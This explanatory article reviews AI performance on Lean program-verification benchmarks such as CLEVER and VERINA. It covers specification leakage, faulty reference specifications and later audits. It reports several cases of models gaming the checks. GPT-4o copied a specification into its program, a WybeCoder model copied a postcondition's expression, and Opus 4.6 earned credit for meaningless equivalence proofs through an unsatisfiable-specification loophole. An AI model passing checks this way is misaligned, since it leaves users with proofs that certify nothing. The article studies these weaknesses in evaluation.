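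In Dafny, Gemini fixed most of its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and then worked on the logic, and its success rate nearly tripled over the 15 rounds. In Verus, its syntax and type errors persisted to the end. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist, and it also misapplied real ones. On the hardest graph algorithms, where a proof has to track a property of the whole graph through every step, models solved almost nothing in any of the three languages.

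## 2025: CLEVER and VERINA ask for the specification too

The vericoding benchmark and *AlgoVeri* give the model a specification. Someone who starts from an English description has to write the specification first, and a mistake in it can make the proof worthless. The postcondition can be too weak, or the precondition too strict. *VerusEval* (2026), which evaluates AI-written specifications for Verus, points out that if the precondition rules out every input, any program meets the specification.

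In 2025, two groups released Lean benchmarks in which the model writes the specification as well as the program and the proof. CLEVER, by Thakur and colleagues, restates HumanEval problems. VERINA, by Ye, Yan and colleagues, draws 189 tasks from other sources. CLEVER accepts a specification only with a proof that it is equivalent to a reference specification, while VERINA relies mostly on tests.

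### Specifications that contain the answer

A specification can be complete and still make a poor test if it contains the algorithm. Thakur and colleagues illustrate this with the Fibonacci numbers, which start with 0 and 1 and continue with the sum of the previous two. In simplified form, their first specification of a program `f` looks like this:

```lean
def fibSpec (f : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) : Prop :=
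  match n with
  | 0     => f 0 = 0
  | 1     => f 1 = 1
  | k + 2 => f (k + 2) = f k + f (k + 1)
```

A model can turn it into a program by copying the right-hand sides:

```lean
def fib : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | 1     => 1
  | k + 2 => fib k + fib (k + 1)
```

The proof then takes almost no thought, because Lean can confirm each case by replacing `fib` with its definition. Thakur and colleagues call such specifications computable and say that they leak the implementation. Their alternative describes the numbers without computing them:

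```lean
inductive IsFib : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | zero : IsFib 0 0
  | one  : IsFib 1 1
  | step (n a b : Nat) :
      IsFib n a → IsFib (n + 1) b → IsFib (n + 2) (a + b)
```

`IsFib n r` means that *r* is the Fibonacci number at position *n*, and the specification requires `IsFib n (f n)` for every *n*. The three rules determine when `IsFib n r` is true, but Lean can't run them to find *r*. A model has to write its own program and prove by induction that the outputs follow the rules.

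The sum `a + b` is still visible, so this version doesn't hide the algorithm. It only prevents a model from copying the text and proving the result by unfolding definitions.

Problem 72 of HumanEval shows that rewriting a specification in this way has risks. The function receives a list and a number *w*, and should return true exactly when the list is a palindrome and its sum is at most *w*. When the specification stated this directly, GPT-4o returned the condition itself as its program and proved it correct by unfolding definitions. Thakur and colleagues then split the condition into four clauses:

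- if the result is true, the list is a palindrome;
- if the result is true, the sum is at most *w*;
- if the list is not a palindrome, the result is false;
- if the sum is greater than *w*, the result is false.

This time GPT-4o wrote a program that compares the list with its reverse, and its proof failed. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that the new form requires real reasoning. But the new form also lost half the meaning. "If the list is not a palindrome, the result is false" is equivalent to "if the result is true, the list is a palindrome", and the two clauses about the sum are equivalent in the same way. No clause requires the result to be true, so a program that always returns false meets the specification.

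### CLEVER's four steps

Thakur and colleagues wrote Lean specifications for 161 of HumanEval's 164 problems. They left out problems 22 and 137 because these rely on Python values of any type, which Lean's strict types can't represent faithfully. They also left out problem 162 because its specification would have had to spell out the MD5 checksum algorithm, and they found no popular Lean library for it. They kept problem 39, which asks for the *n*th Fibonacci number that is also prime, although nobody had proved that there are infinitely many such numbers, so a program that searches for the next one might never stop. Each specification took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review.

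For each problem, a model has to complete four steps:

1. Write a Lean specification from the English description, without seeing the reference specification.
2. Prove that the two specifications are equivalent.
3. Write a Lean program.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference specification.

A problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts both proofs. The proof in step 4 uses the reference specification rather than the model's own, so a model that misreads the description can still get credit for a correct program.

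Step 2 requires a proof of this theorem, where *R* is the reference specification and *S* is the model's:

```
∀ f, (∀ x, R(f, x)) ↔ (∀ x, S(f, x))
```

Here *f* stands for any function of the right type and *x* for any input. In words, a function satisfies the reference specification on every input exactly when it satisfies the model's specification on every input. The two specifications can look different as long as they accept the same functions.

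The theorem compares behaviour over all inputs together, which matters because some references involve several inputs at once. In one example from the prompts that Thakur and colleagues gave to the models, the reference for absolute value requires, among other things, that *f*(−*x*) equal *f*(*x*) and that the two add up to 2*x* when *x* is not negative. The model's specification in that example defines *f*(*x*) as *x* for non-negative numbers and −*x* for negative ones. A function that is right for 3 and wrong for −3 meets the model's specification at the input 3 but violates the reference there. Over all inputs, however, both specifications accept only the absolute value function, so they are equivalent.

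*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) points out a loophole in the same wording. If a reference contradicts itself on even one input, no function can meet it, so it is equivalent to any other specification that no function can meet. A model could then pass step 2 with a useless specification. The paper suggests comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably meets each of them. The second suggestion is safer, because the input-by-input comparison would reject the correct answer in the absolute-value example.

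### One problem out of 161

Thakur and colleagues tested four language models with one or two solved examples in the prompt. They also gave two of the models' proofs to COPRA, an agent that asks a language model for one proof step at a time and shows it Lean's remaining goals and error messages. Each method could retry a step until Lean accepted the result or 600 seconds had passed. The table gives the number of problems out of 161:

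| Model and method | Specification proved equivalent | Program proved correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4o with COPRA | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 with COPRA | 2 | 14 | 1 |

The only problem that any method solved completely was number 53, which asks for the sum of two integers. The reference specification requires that *f*(*x*, *y*) − *x* − *y* be 0, so that it doesn't give away the program. The model's specification is *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y*, and Lean's arithmetic tactics can prove the two equivalent by rearranging terms.

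The models did much better at writing programs than at proving them correct. For 83% of the problems, o4-mini wrote a Lean program that compiled and passed a few example tests, but it proved only three programs correct. Equivalence proofs were even harder, and the successful ones averaged 16 to 38 lines, depending on the method, compared with 6 to 14 lines for proofs of program correctness.

Thakur and colleagues say the combined score was low because problems with easy specifications tend to have hard correctness proofs. Their numbers don't support this. Claude 3.7 with COPRA certified 2 specifications and 14 programs. If the two kinds of success were unrelated, they would overlap on 0.17 problems on average, but they overlapped on one. The combined score was low because both kinds of success were rare.

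### VERINA's separate scores

VERINA has 189 tasks. Ye and colleagues translated 49 of them by hand from the Dafny solutions to MBPP problems. Another 59 are Clover textbook programs that o3-mini translated and people then corrected. The other 81 come from students in a program verification course, who found problems on sites such as LeetCode and solved them in Lean. At least two of the researchers reviewed each task.

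One task is to remove the element at position *k* from an array. The precondition requires *k* to be smaller than the array's length. The postcondition requires the result to have one element fewer, with everything before position *k* unchanged and everything after it moved one place to the left. Each task also has tests, typically 5 positive and 12 negative. A positive test is a correct pair of input and output, such as `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` with *k* = 2 and the result `[1, 2, 4, 5]`. A negative test has either a forbidden input, such as *k* = 5 for the same array, or a wrong output, such as `[2, 2, 4, 5]`.

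A model can attempt the code, the specification and the proof separately. VERINA grades code with the positive tests, and Lean checks the proofs. For specifications, Ye and colleagues define four properties. *P* and *Q* are the reference's precondition and postcondition, *P*′ and *Q*′ are the model's, *x* is any input and *y* is any output:

| Property | Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
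| Sound precondition | *P*(*x*) ⇒ *P*′(*x*) | The specification excludes an input that the program must handle |
| Complete precondition | *P*′(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*) | The specification includes an input that the program need not handle |
| Sound postcondition | *P*(*x*) ∧ *Q*′(*x*, *y*) ⇒ *Q*(*x*, *y*) | The specification accepts a wrong output |
| Complete postcondition | *P*(*x*) ∧ *Q*(*x*, *y*) ⇒ *Q*′(*x*, *y*) | The specification rejects a correct output |

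For the array task, requiring *k* to be less than the length minus one is unsound, because it excludes the last element. Requiring *k* to be less than the length plus one is incomplete, because it allows a position just past the end.

In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) show why preconditions need their own score. They wrote a specification for the task "return any integer greater than *x*" with a correct postcondition and a precondition that is always false. The specification passed every test of its postcondition, although its precondition excluded all three inputs the program had to handle.

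VERINA's grader first uses a language model to try to prove the four conditions. If that fails, it checks them on the test cases. Some specifications contain phrases such as "for every list", which Lean can't always evaluate directly. When it can't, the grader searches up to 1,000 random values for a counterexample. If this is also inconclusive, it reports the result as unknown.

In practice, the evaluation relies almost entirely on tests. Of the specifications that o4-mini wrote, 51.0% passed the tests, but the provers could confirm at most 3.7%. Ye and colleagues examined 20 randomly chosen specifications that had passed without a proof and judged all of them correct. That is reassuring, though a sample of 20 can't rule out an error rate as high as 14%.

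### Compilation errors and failed proofs

The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%. Its success rate on proofs was 4.9%. These figures are for one attempt per task. The detailed results for code and postconditions show where o3 failed:

| o3's answers | Did not compile | Failed | Unknown | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
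| Code | 25.8% | 1.6% | – | 72.6% |
| Postcondition, soundness | 23.1% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 60.2% |
| Postcondition, completeness | 23.1% | 2.3% | 17.5% | 57.1% |

When o3's code compiled, it passed the tests 98% of the time. Few of its postconditions were demonstrably wrong, and most of the rest either didn't compile or were too complicated for the grader. The scores for code and specifications therefore mostly measured how well o3 knew Lean, and probably understate how well it understood the tasks.

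Proofs were harder. Goedel Prover V2, a model trained to prove theorems in Lean, succeeded on 11.2% of the tasks in one attempt. Ye and colleagues also let models revise a failed proof up to 64 times using Lean's error messages, which raised the best success rate to 20.1%. Revising worked better than making the same number of fresh attempts, so the error messages were useful. It also worked better than COPRA when both had a limit of 350,000 tokens per problem, with o4-mini proving 14.3% of the tasks by revising and 7.9% with COPRA.

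The gains were much smaller on harder tasks. After 64 revisions, o4-mini's success rate had risen from 7.4% to 22.2% on the tasks translated from Dafny, but only from 1.2% to 6.2% on the students' tasks. The proofs also grew longer with each revision. Those by Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually averaged more than 1,200 characters, while the human-written proofs averaged 170. Models often proved small facts step by step because they didn't find the library theorem that already stated them.

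VERINA also has an end-to-end test. The model receives only the description and the function's signature, writes the code and the specification independently, and must then prove that its code meets the reference specification. Using the reference prevents a model from repeating its code as the specification and then offering a trivial proof. o3 got both the code and the specification right on 41.2% of the tasks. With the proof included, the best score was 3.2%, or about six tasks.

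### Proved equivalence compared with tests

CLEVER's rule gives a stronger guarantee, but it assumes that the description has only one correct reading. Problem 124, the date checker, requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether a month can have a single digit. If the reference requires two digits and the model's specification allows one, the two can't be proved equivalent, although either reading is defensible. Sosso and colleagues found 13 CLEVER problems where the reference was sound but none of their best system's specifications matched it, because those specifications followed other valid readings.

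Many disagreements concern unusual inputs. Suppose the reference specification for finding the largest element of a list doesn't restrict the output for the empty list, while the model's specification requires 0. The two agree on every nonempty list, but they aren't equivalent because the reference also accepts a program that returns 7 for the empty list. Of the 142 differences that Sosso and colleagues classified, 73 were at the boundary of the allowed inputs.

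VERINA doesn't fully avoid this problem. If its reference precondition excludes the empty list but the model's allows it, a negative test with an empty list will mark the model's specification as incomplete. Ye and colleagues made such disagreements less likely by rewriting the descriptions to state the inputs and outputs in detail. Their median description has 110 words, whereas CLEVER kept HumanEval's docstrings, which are mostly short.

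The main weakness of tests is that they can accept a wrong specification. One VERINA task is to add two numbers stored as lists of digits in reverse order. o4-mini's postcondition checked the arithmetic but did not forbid leading zeros, so it accepted `[2, 1, 0]`, which stands for 012. VERINA caught the mistake only because one of its negative tests contains that output. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes wrong constraints that random testing missed because all the generated test cases happened to satisfy them.

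The size of this effect on a score depends on the negative tests. *Verus-SpecGym* took such tests from Codeforces, where contestants try to break each other's programs. When it graded specifications only on whether they accepted valid examples, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59%. When the specifications also had to reject bad inputs and outputs, the scores fell to 58% and 51%, and the gap between the models shrank from 18 points to 7. VERINA's negative tests are small changes to correct examples, so they may miss errors that contestants' attacks would find.

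A correct specification can also fail under both methods. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol specify a VERINA program that removes duplicates from a list and sorts it. Its specification required a strictly increasing list with the same members as the input, which is equivalent to the reference's requirement of the deduplicated input in sorted order. An automatic search found no proof of this equivalence, and the testing software recorded 20 failures out of 20 because Lean couldn't determine whether the test statements were true. Nair and colleagues treat the failed search as inconclusive, but CLEVER gives no credit to a model that can't find the proof.

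Ye and colleagues object that CLEVER needs a reference specification, and that a developer who already had one would have no reason to generate another. The objection is weak because a benchmark needs some standard for grading, and VERINA uses reference specifications too. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) avoids them by checking whether a specification is equivalent to the code it accompanies. On the 50 handwritten Dafny solutions to MBPP problems, this check exposed nine faulty examples that an earlier review had missed. But if the code and the specification reflect the same misunderstanding of the description, they will still pass the check.

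### What the researchers concluded about AI

Both groups concluded that the AI models of 2025 were far from writing verified programs on their own. Thakur and colleagues explain that proofs about programs must follow every branch and recursive call, so the tactics that finish many short mathematical proofs rarely suffice. Ye and colleagues identify proof as the main bottleneck and call for better theorem provers. In discussing contamination, they also argue that the gap between models' performance on code and on proofs suggests models lack a deep understanding of the algorithms they use.

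The results don't establish that stronger claim. Depending on the model, between 13% and 36% of the failed proofs in VERINA named a tactic, theorem or other item that Lean didn't recognize, an error that reflects a gap in knowledge of Lean. Experiments by Shefer and colleagues also suggest that some of the difficulty is specific to Lean. In Dafny, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote verified programs for most of their HumanEval problems, while the newer Claude 3.7 with COPRA managed 14 of 161 in CLEVER. The comparison is rough because the problems and specifications differ, but a model that supplies working loop invariants for most of these problems must have some grasp of why its programs are correct. Lean leaves more of the proof to the model, and CLEVER allowed only 600 seconds.

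The low scores were therefore good evidence that models couldn't yet reliably produce Lean proofs about programs, but they gave little reason to expect this to remain difficult for long. By May 2026, agents tested by Sosso and colleagues had solved most of CLEVER's sound problems, and researchers had found faulty reference specifications in both benchmarks.

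## December 2025 to 2026: high scores and faulty specifications

The best prover that Ye and colleagues tested on VERINA in 2025 solved 20.1% of the proof tasks, after up to 64 revisions. That December, the company Harmonic reported 96.8% for Aristotle, a system it had built to prove mathematical theorems. Other groups soon reported large gains on both VERINA and CLEVER, and in the process found dozens of errors in the two benchmarks that had made models look worse than they were in some cases and better in others.

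### What Aristotle proved and disproved

In VERINA's proof task, the prover receives a finished program *C* with its precondition *P* and postcondition *Q*. It has to prove that the output is right for every allowed input:

```
∀ x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x))
```

If a program gives a wrong output for even one allowed input, the statement that it is correct is false and can't be proved. Harmonic therefore also gave Aristotle credit for disproving statements. According to *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025), Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 statements and disproved 23.

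Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes the refutation of a VERINA program that picks the *k* most frequent numbers in a list. The postcondition requires numbers with equal frequency to appear in order of first occurrence. Aristotle's counterexample was the list `[4, 1, 2, 1, 4]` with *k* = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, so 4 has to come first, but the program breaks this rule. Harmonic blames the postcondition rather than the program.

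A refutation is an achievement for a prover, and a programmer would want to know about the counterexample, but it also means that VERINA's program or specification is wrong. Aristotle proved 84.7% of the programs correct, and the other 12 points of its score come from errors in the benchmark. Because 23 of the statements are false, no system could have proved more than 166, and Aristotle proved 96% of those.

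Later comparisons don't always report proofs and refutations separately. *Eureka* (2026) lists a score of 100% for another system, Aleph Prover, and notes that the split between the two is unknown. If VERINA still contained false statements when Aleph Prover ran on it, some of the system's successes must have been refutations.

An outside test of Aristotle gave a lower score than Harmonic's own test. Sosso and colleagues ran several provers on a version of VERINA with 183 entries that they considered correct, and Aristotle proved 132 of them. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, proved 136 with the model Opus 4.5. Numina-Lean-Agent, which adds more search tools to Claude Code, proved 159. The setup differed from Harmonic's, so the reason for Aristotle's lower score is unclear.

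Refutations reveal only some of a benchmark's faults. If a specification is too weak, the program still meets it, and the proof is often easier. Some of Aristotle's 160 proofs may therefore establish less than the task's description requires.

### Goedel-Code-Prover: splitting a theorem into lemmas

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to prove programs correct in Lean. The model first splits the theorem into lemmas (smaller statements that together imply it), then splits the hardest lemmas again, rather than writing a whole proof at once.

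Each proposed split has to pass two checks. First, Lean must accept a proof that the lemmas imply the original theorem. But a false lemma can imply anything, as any theorem follows from the claim that a list is empty and has a positive length. Second, the system therefore tests every lemma on random inputs and discards the whole split if it finds a counterexample.

A split that passes receives a score for how much simpler it makes the problem. The system counts the logical and program operators in the theorem *G* and in each lemma *L*ᵢ, and writes these counts as *d*:

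```
combined size = T · log( Σ exp(d(Lᵢ) / T) )
score = 1 − combined size / d(G)
```

The combined size is slightly more than that of the largest lemma, and the constant *T* controls how much the smaller ones add. One of the paper's examples is a function that finds the only number without a duplicate in a list. Its correctness theorem has 18 operators, and the two lemmas have 7 and 8. If *T* is 1, the combined size is 8.3 and the score is 0.54. Splitting off a lemma as complicated as the original theorem would earn no score.

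After splitting, the model tries to prove each lemma, with up to 128 rounds of corrections based on Lean's error messages. The system repeats the whole process up to 32 times per problem and accepts the first complete proof. The finished proofs average 130 to 167 lines, depending on the benchmark, whereas the successful correctness proofs that Thakur and colleagues reported for CLEVER in 2025 averaged 6 to 14 lines.

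Goedel-Code-Prover proved 54.0% of CLEVER's programs correct, compared with at most 23.6% for the general-purpose reasoning models that Li and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2 had written the programs and people had checked them, so the test covered only the last of CLEVER's four steps. The comparison also favours the new system, because the other models wrote 128 separate proofs per problem without seeing Lean's errors. Li and colleagues say that the systems did not use equal amounts of computation.

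On VERINA, they swapped parts of the system to see which mattered most:

| Model that splits the theorem | Model that proves the lemmas | VERINA score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |

Most of the gain came from splitting the theorem, which also works with models that have no special training for it. Repeated runs mattered a great deal too. The trained system scored 29.1% with one run per problem instead of 32.

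Li and colleagues report separately that the system disproved 23 VERINA statements. The 68.8% excludes these, and counting refutations, as Harmonic does, would raise the score to 81%.

### WybeCoder: writing the program and the proof together

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the model also writes the program. The model has to use loops and variables that change, as most ordinary software does, and supply the loop invariants. It writes in Velvet, a language inside Lean that works much like Dafny. An SMT solver proves the routine facts about the program, and the model proves the rest in Lean.

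They compared two ways to organize the work. In the simpler one, one agent writes everything, reads Lean's errors and tries again, for up to 32 turns. In the other, separate agents work in parallel, each on one unproved fact. If a fact appears unprovable, its agent can ask for a change to the program or its invariants. Every invariant has a name, which lets the system keep finished proofs that the change doesn't affect.

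The simpler method did better on VERINA with three of the four main models. Its best result was 74.1%, with Opus 4.5 and 16 independent agents per problem. The *WybeCoder* project page lists this as 128 proofs and 12 refutations. A refutation had to show that, for some allowed input, no output would meet the postcondition. This is stricter than Harmonic's requirement, because an error in VERINA's own program doesn't matter when the model can write a different one.

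The same setup solved 100 of the 161 problems in CLEVER (62.1%). Gloeckle and colleagues had translated the specifications into Velvet and repaired those that no program could meet, so this result isn't directly comparable with other CLEVER scores.

Some specifications here also leaked the program, a problem Thakur and colleagues had tried to avoid in CLEVER. One VERINA postcondition contains a Lean expression that counts the numbers below a threshold, and a model copied that expression into its program. To stop this, the researchers had a language model reject programs that only wrapped a ready-made calculation. With this check, GPT-5's success rate in one test fell from 75.1% to 51.9%.

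Gloeckle and colleagues argue that Aristotle's 96.8% is hard to interpret because Harmonic did not control for such leaks. The objection is weaker for Aristotle because it was given its programs and did not write them. But even a program written by someone else is easy to prove correct if it repeats its own specification.

### An audit of CLEVER

CLEVER also asks the model to write the specification, and in 2025 the best systems completed all four of its steps on only one problem. In 2026, Sosso and colleagues at Aarhus University tested three agents on the benchmark: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, and the open-source OpenHands with Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. All three could inspect Lean's goals and error messages and search its libraries. Each had one attempt per task, with a limit of one hour for Claude Code and Codex and four hours for Kimi, which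 ran on slower hardware.

An agent that couldn't prove its specification equivalent to the reference had to report that it had failed, that one of the specifications was wrong, or that both were reasonable readings of the description. For either of the last two, it also had to give an argument or a counterexample.

The first prompt gave little more than the task. Opus 4.6 proved equivalence for 59 of the 161 entries. It attributed the problem to the reference in 66 entries, to its own specification in nine and to both in one. It considered both readings defensible in another 22. It ran out of time on only the remaining four, so failure to find a proof was a minor problem.

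A second prompt added guidelines that Claude had derived from its first run, along with examples and test cases. With it, Opus 4.6 found only two errors of its own, but it proved equivalence for 56 entries, three fewer than before. A third prompt called for several specifications for each of the other 105 entries, to cover every reasonable reading. Opus 4.6 wrote 290 specifications, but only 15 of them, covering 11 entries, matched a reference.

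Sosso and colleagues combined these results and concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were faulty. Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted every finding. The other two agents, which had no part in the original verdicts, together found faults in nearly all of the same specifications.

### How the specifications went wrong

In 48 of the 80 faulty references, the error came from the way the specification was written in Lean. The most common one was "and" in place of "implies", which affected 15 references. Problem 49 asks for the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by *p*. In simplified form, the reference and its likely intention are:

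```lean
0 < p ∧ result = 2 ^ n % p    -- as written
0 < p → result = 2 ^ n % p    -- as intended
```

The second line requires the right result whenever *p* is positive. The first also requires *p* to be positive, so when *p* is 0 the condition is false whatever the program returns, and no program can meet the specification on every input.

Another 12 references had operator precedence errors, the kind of mistake that broke HumanEval's original date checker. Lean parses `A ∧ B → C` as `(A ∧ B) → C`. If the intended meaning was `A ∧ (B → C)`, any program that makes `A` false will pass. Because of this error in problem 51, where the task is to remove the vowels from a text, a program that always returns an empty string passes. Other errors come from Lean's natural numbers, where 3 − 5 is 0. Problem 153 subtracts the number of lowercase letters in a name from the number of capitals, and its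 reference turns every negative answer into zero.

In 21 cases the reference described the wrong task. For problem 94, it picked the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest, and for problem 89, it described decryption instead of a simple encryption.

Thakur and colleagues had described CLEVER as manually curated and free of specifications that allow vacuous solutions. They spent about 40 minutes writing and reviewing each specification. Half were still wrong, which suggests that careful reading is a poor way to check them.

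Problem 30 is one of the 13 entries where the reference is sound but CLEVER's rule rejects other valid readings. The task is to return only the positive numbers in a list. The agents required the numbers to stay in their original order, while the reference allows any order.

### One set of results, several scores

The audit produced very different success rates depending on the standard. The rows combine each agent's runs where it had more than one:

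| Standard | Entries | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification judged valid | 161 | 159 | 150 | 140 |
| Specification proved equivalent to the reference | 161 | 67 | 60 | 46 |
| Program proved to meet the reference | 161 | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| Program proved to meet the reference, sound entries only | 78 | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| Equivalence and program both proved (CLEVER's rule) | 161 | 59 | 56 | 35 |
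| Program proved to meet the agent's own valid specification | 157 | 151 | 142 | 118 |

The best agent solved 59 of 161 problems, or 37%, under CLEVER's rule. It solved 96.2% under the standard in the last row, which excludes only the four entries that are impossible for reasons other than the reference specification.

The last row also depends the most on judgement. An agent running the same model decided whether each specification was a fair reading of the description, and Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected only Opus 4.6's work. On the 78 entries with a sound reference and no other defect, Opus 4.6 met CLEVER's full rule for 59, with both proofs checked by Lean. This gives a more cautious figure of 76%, which is a low estimate because it still counts 12 entries with several valid readings as failures.

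The faulty references lowered some scores and raised others. Opus 4.6 proved programs correct on 90% of the sound entries but only 42% of the faulty ones, many of which no program could satisfy. But 34 of its 104 successful programs met a wrong specification. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries where the error had weakened the specification. Goedel-Code-Prover's 54.0% on CLEVER has the same weakness, since half of the references it worked from were faulty.

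### Specifications that no program can meet

Opus 4.6 also received credit for two meaningless equivalence proofs through the loophole in CLEVER's definition of equivalence. One was for problem 67, about mangoes, in which the program reads the numbers of apples and oranges from a text. The reference specification doesn't cover texts without these numbers, and no output can satisfy it for such texts. Opus 4.6 wrote a specification that was also impossible to satisfy on some input. Since no program can satisfy either specification, they count as equivalent.

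The other case was problem 160, where a helper function supplied by the benchmark returns no value after a division by zero. The loophole can raise only the score for specifications, because to solve the whole problem a model must also prove that some program meets the reference specification, and no program can meet an impossible one.

Problem 160 is one of the four impossible entries. Two others depend on conjectures that were open when Sosso and colleagues wrote. Problem 123 uses the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. The conjecture is that the sequence reaches 1 from every starting number. The program has to list the odd numbers in the sequence, and a proof that it does so for every starting number would essentially prove the conjecture. Problem 39 depends on the conjecture that there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers.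 Neither problem causes trouble in HumanEval, because its unit tests try only a few inputs.

The fourth is problem 32, which asks for a root of a polynomial. CLEVER requires the answer to be a fraction, but *x*³ + 2 has a real root and no fractional one. CLEVER's own program was also wrong, because it used Newton's method, which alternates forever between two values for some polynomials. In an earlier experiment, Claude Code found this fault and replaced Newton's method with repeated halving of an interval that contains the root.

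### Finding weak specifications with tests

Finding such errors through proofs takes a lot of work. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* presents LeetProof, a system that checks a specification with random tests before anyone tries to prove a program correct. For each known input and output, it checks that the precondition allows the input and that the postcondition accepts the output. It then changes the output slightly, for example by flipping true to false or removing an element from a list, and checks that the postcondition rejects the result.

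This check easily catches a common mistake. Suppose a program should return true exactly when a list is sorted, but the postcondition requires only that the list be sorted if the result is true. For a sorted list, the test changes the correct output from true to false, and the postcondition still accepts it. The postcondition would therefore accept a program that always returns false.

LeetProof's developers found 18 faulty entries in CLEVER this way, and 13 in VERINA after nine minutes of testing. They also compared VERINA's references with specifications from LeetProof, using Aristotle as the prover. This took about eight hours and brought the VERINA total to 16. Twelve of the 16 had postconditions that were too weak. Ye and colleagues had corrected 15 of the 16 by the time the paper appeared.

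The method assumes that each input has only one correct output. It flagged problem 30 in CLEVER because the reference accepts the positive numbers in any order, which Sosso and colleagues consider a legitimate reading. It also missed most of the faulty references in CLEVER that the audit later found.

LeetProof can also write specifications. Aristotle proved 150 of LeetProof's 188 VERINA specifications equivalent to the references. The developers examined the other 38 and judged five of them wrong or too strict, fewer than the 16 faulty references. The developers were grading their own system, so the comparison needs some caution, but it suggests that AI-written specifications can be at least as reliable as those in these benchmarks.

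VERINA's tests for grading specifications also had gaps. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, extended them to make VerinaPlus, much as HumanEval+ had extended HumanEval. The hard part was finding wrong outputs that a faulty specification would accept. They had six older models write specifications for the VERINA tasks, then had GPT-5.3-Codex write incorrect programs that still met them. For instance, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The empty list is then added to the tests as a wrong output that a good specification must reject.

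| | VERINA | VerinaPlus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct input-output pairs per task | 5.9 | 370 |
| Wrong outputs per task | 12.7 | 1,114 |
| Forbidden inputs per task | 0.65 | 119 |
| GPT-5.5's score for code | 96.83% | 86.24% |
| GPT-5.5's score for specifications | 68.78% | 44.44% |

The new tests rejected 20 of the 183 GPT-5.5 programs and 46 of the 130 GPT-5.5 specifications previously graded correct. Scores also fell for the seven other models. The tests settled many cases that VERINA's grader had left undecided, which narrowed the range of possible scores for Claude Opus 4.7's specifications from 13 percentage points to 5.

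The reported drop in specification scores may be somewhat overstated. As Bai and colleagues describe the procedure, an output counts as wrong if it differs from the reference program's. On a task with several right answers, this would penalize a specification for accepting right answers other than the reference program's.

LeetProof's result is much better than GPT-5.5's 44.44%, but GPT-5.5 had one attempt and no worked examples, while LeetProof could test a specification and revise it. The gap suggests that a model can easily fix many specification errors once testing reveals them.

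### Whether the agents had seen CLEVER before

CLEVER went online in February 2025, before OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI released the models in the audit, so some of the improvement could come from contamination. Sosso and colleagues doubt that contamination explains much. The public files contain complete correctness proofs for only four problems and no equivalence proofs, so the models had little to copy. A model that had memorized the reference specifications would also tend to reproduce their errors, but the agents wrote different specifications and explained what was wrong with the references.

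They also tested GPT-5.1, whose training data end in September 2024, on 16 randomly chosen entries. It flagged seven of the nine faulty references and none of the sound ones. It completed 11 of the 16 problems against its own valid specifications, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4. The sample is small, and GPT-5.1 had probably seen the HumanEval problems in Python. Still, it could not have trained on CLEVER, and it did far better than the 2025 results would suggest.

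### Models, tools and the benchmark

The errors in CLEVER can't explain the rise from 1 to 59 solved problems, because the reference specifications were the same in both tests. Better models and agents must account for nearly all of the increase.

Several experiments kept the model fixed and changed only the tools or methods it used. Gloeckle and colleagues cite an informal test in which Opus 4.5 solved 10% of VERINA's proof tasks with 16 rounds of revision. In the Aarhus experiment, the same model proved 74% of the sound entries when it ran in Claude Code with Lean tools. Li and colleagues raised the score of an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 20.1% to 44.9% by splitting theorems into lemmas. *P³* (2026) reports a smaller gain for Gemini 3 Pro, which already had Lean tools. Its score rose from 59.3% to 72.0% when it planned the program and its proof together.

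But tools did little for the models of early 2025. Claude 3.7 already had Lean's feedback through COPRA, and it proved only 14 of CLEVER's 161 programs correct. The contamination check measures the models' own contribution most clearly, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 used the same software, prompts and time limit. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80 proof attempts and GPT-5.4 in 52. Newer models thus did much better even with the same tools, although CLEVER may have been in GPT-5.4's training data, which could explain some of the difference.

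The longer time limit mattered less than it might seem. Thakur and colleagues had stopped each attempt after ten minutes, while the Aarhus agents had at least an hour. But the median proof attempt took 6.7 minutes with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 minutes with GPT-5.4, so most attempts would have finished within the old limit. The median cost with Opus 4.6 was $1.17.

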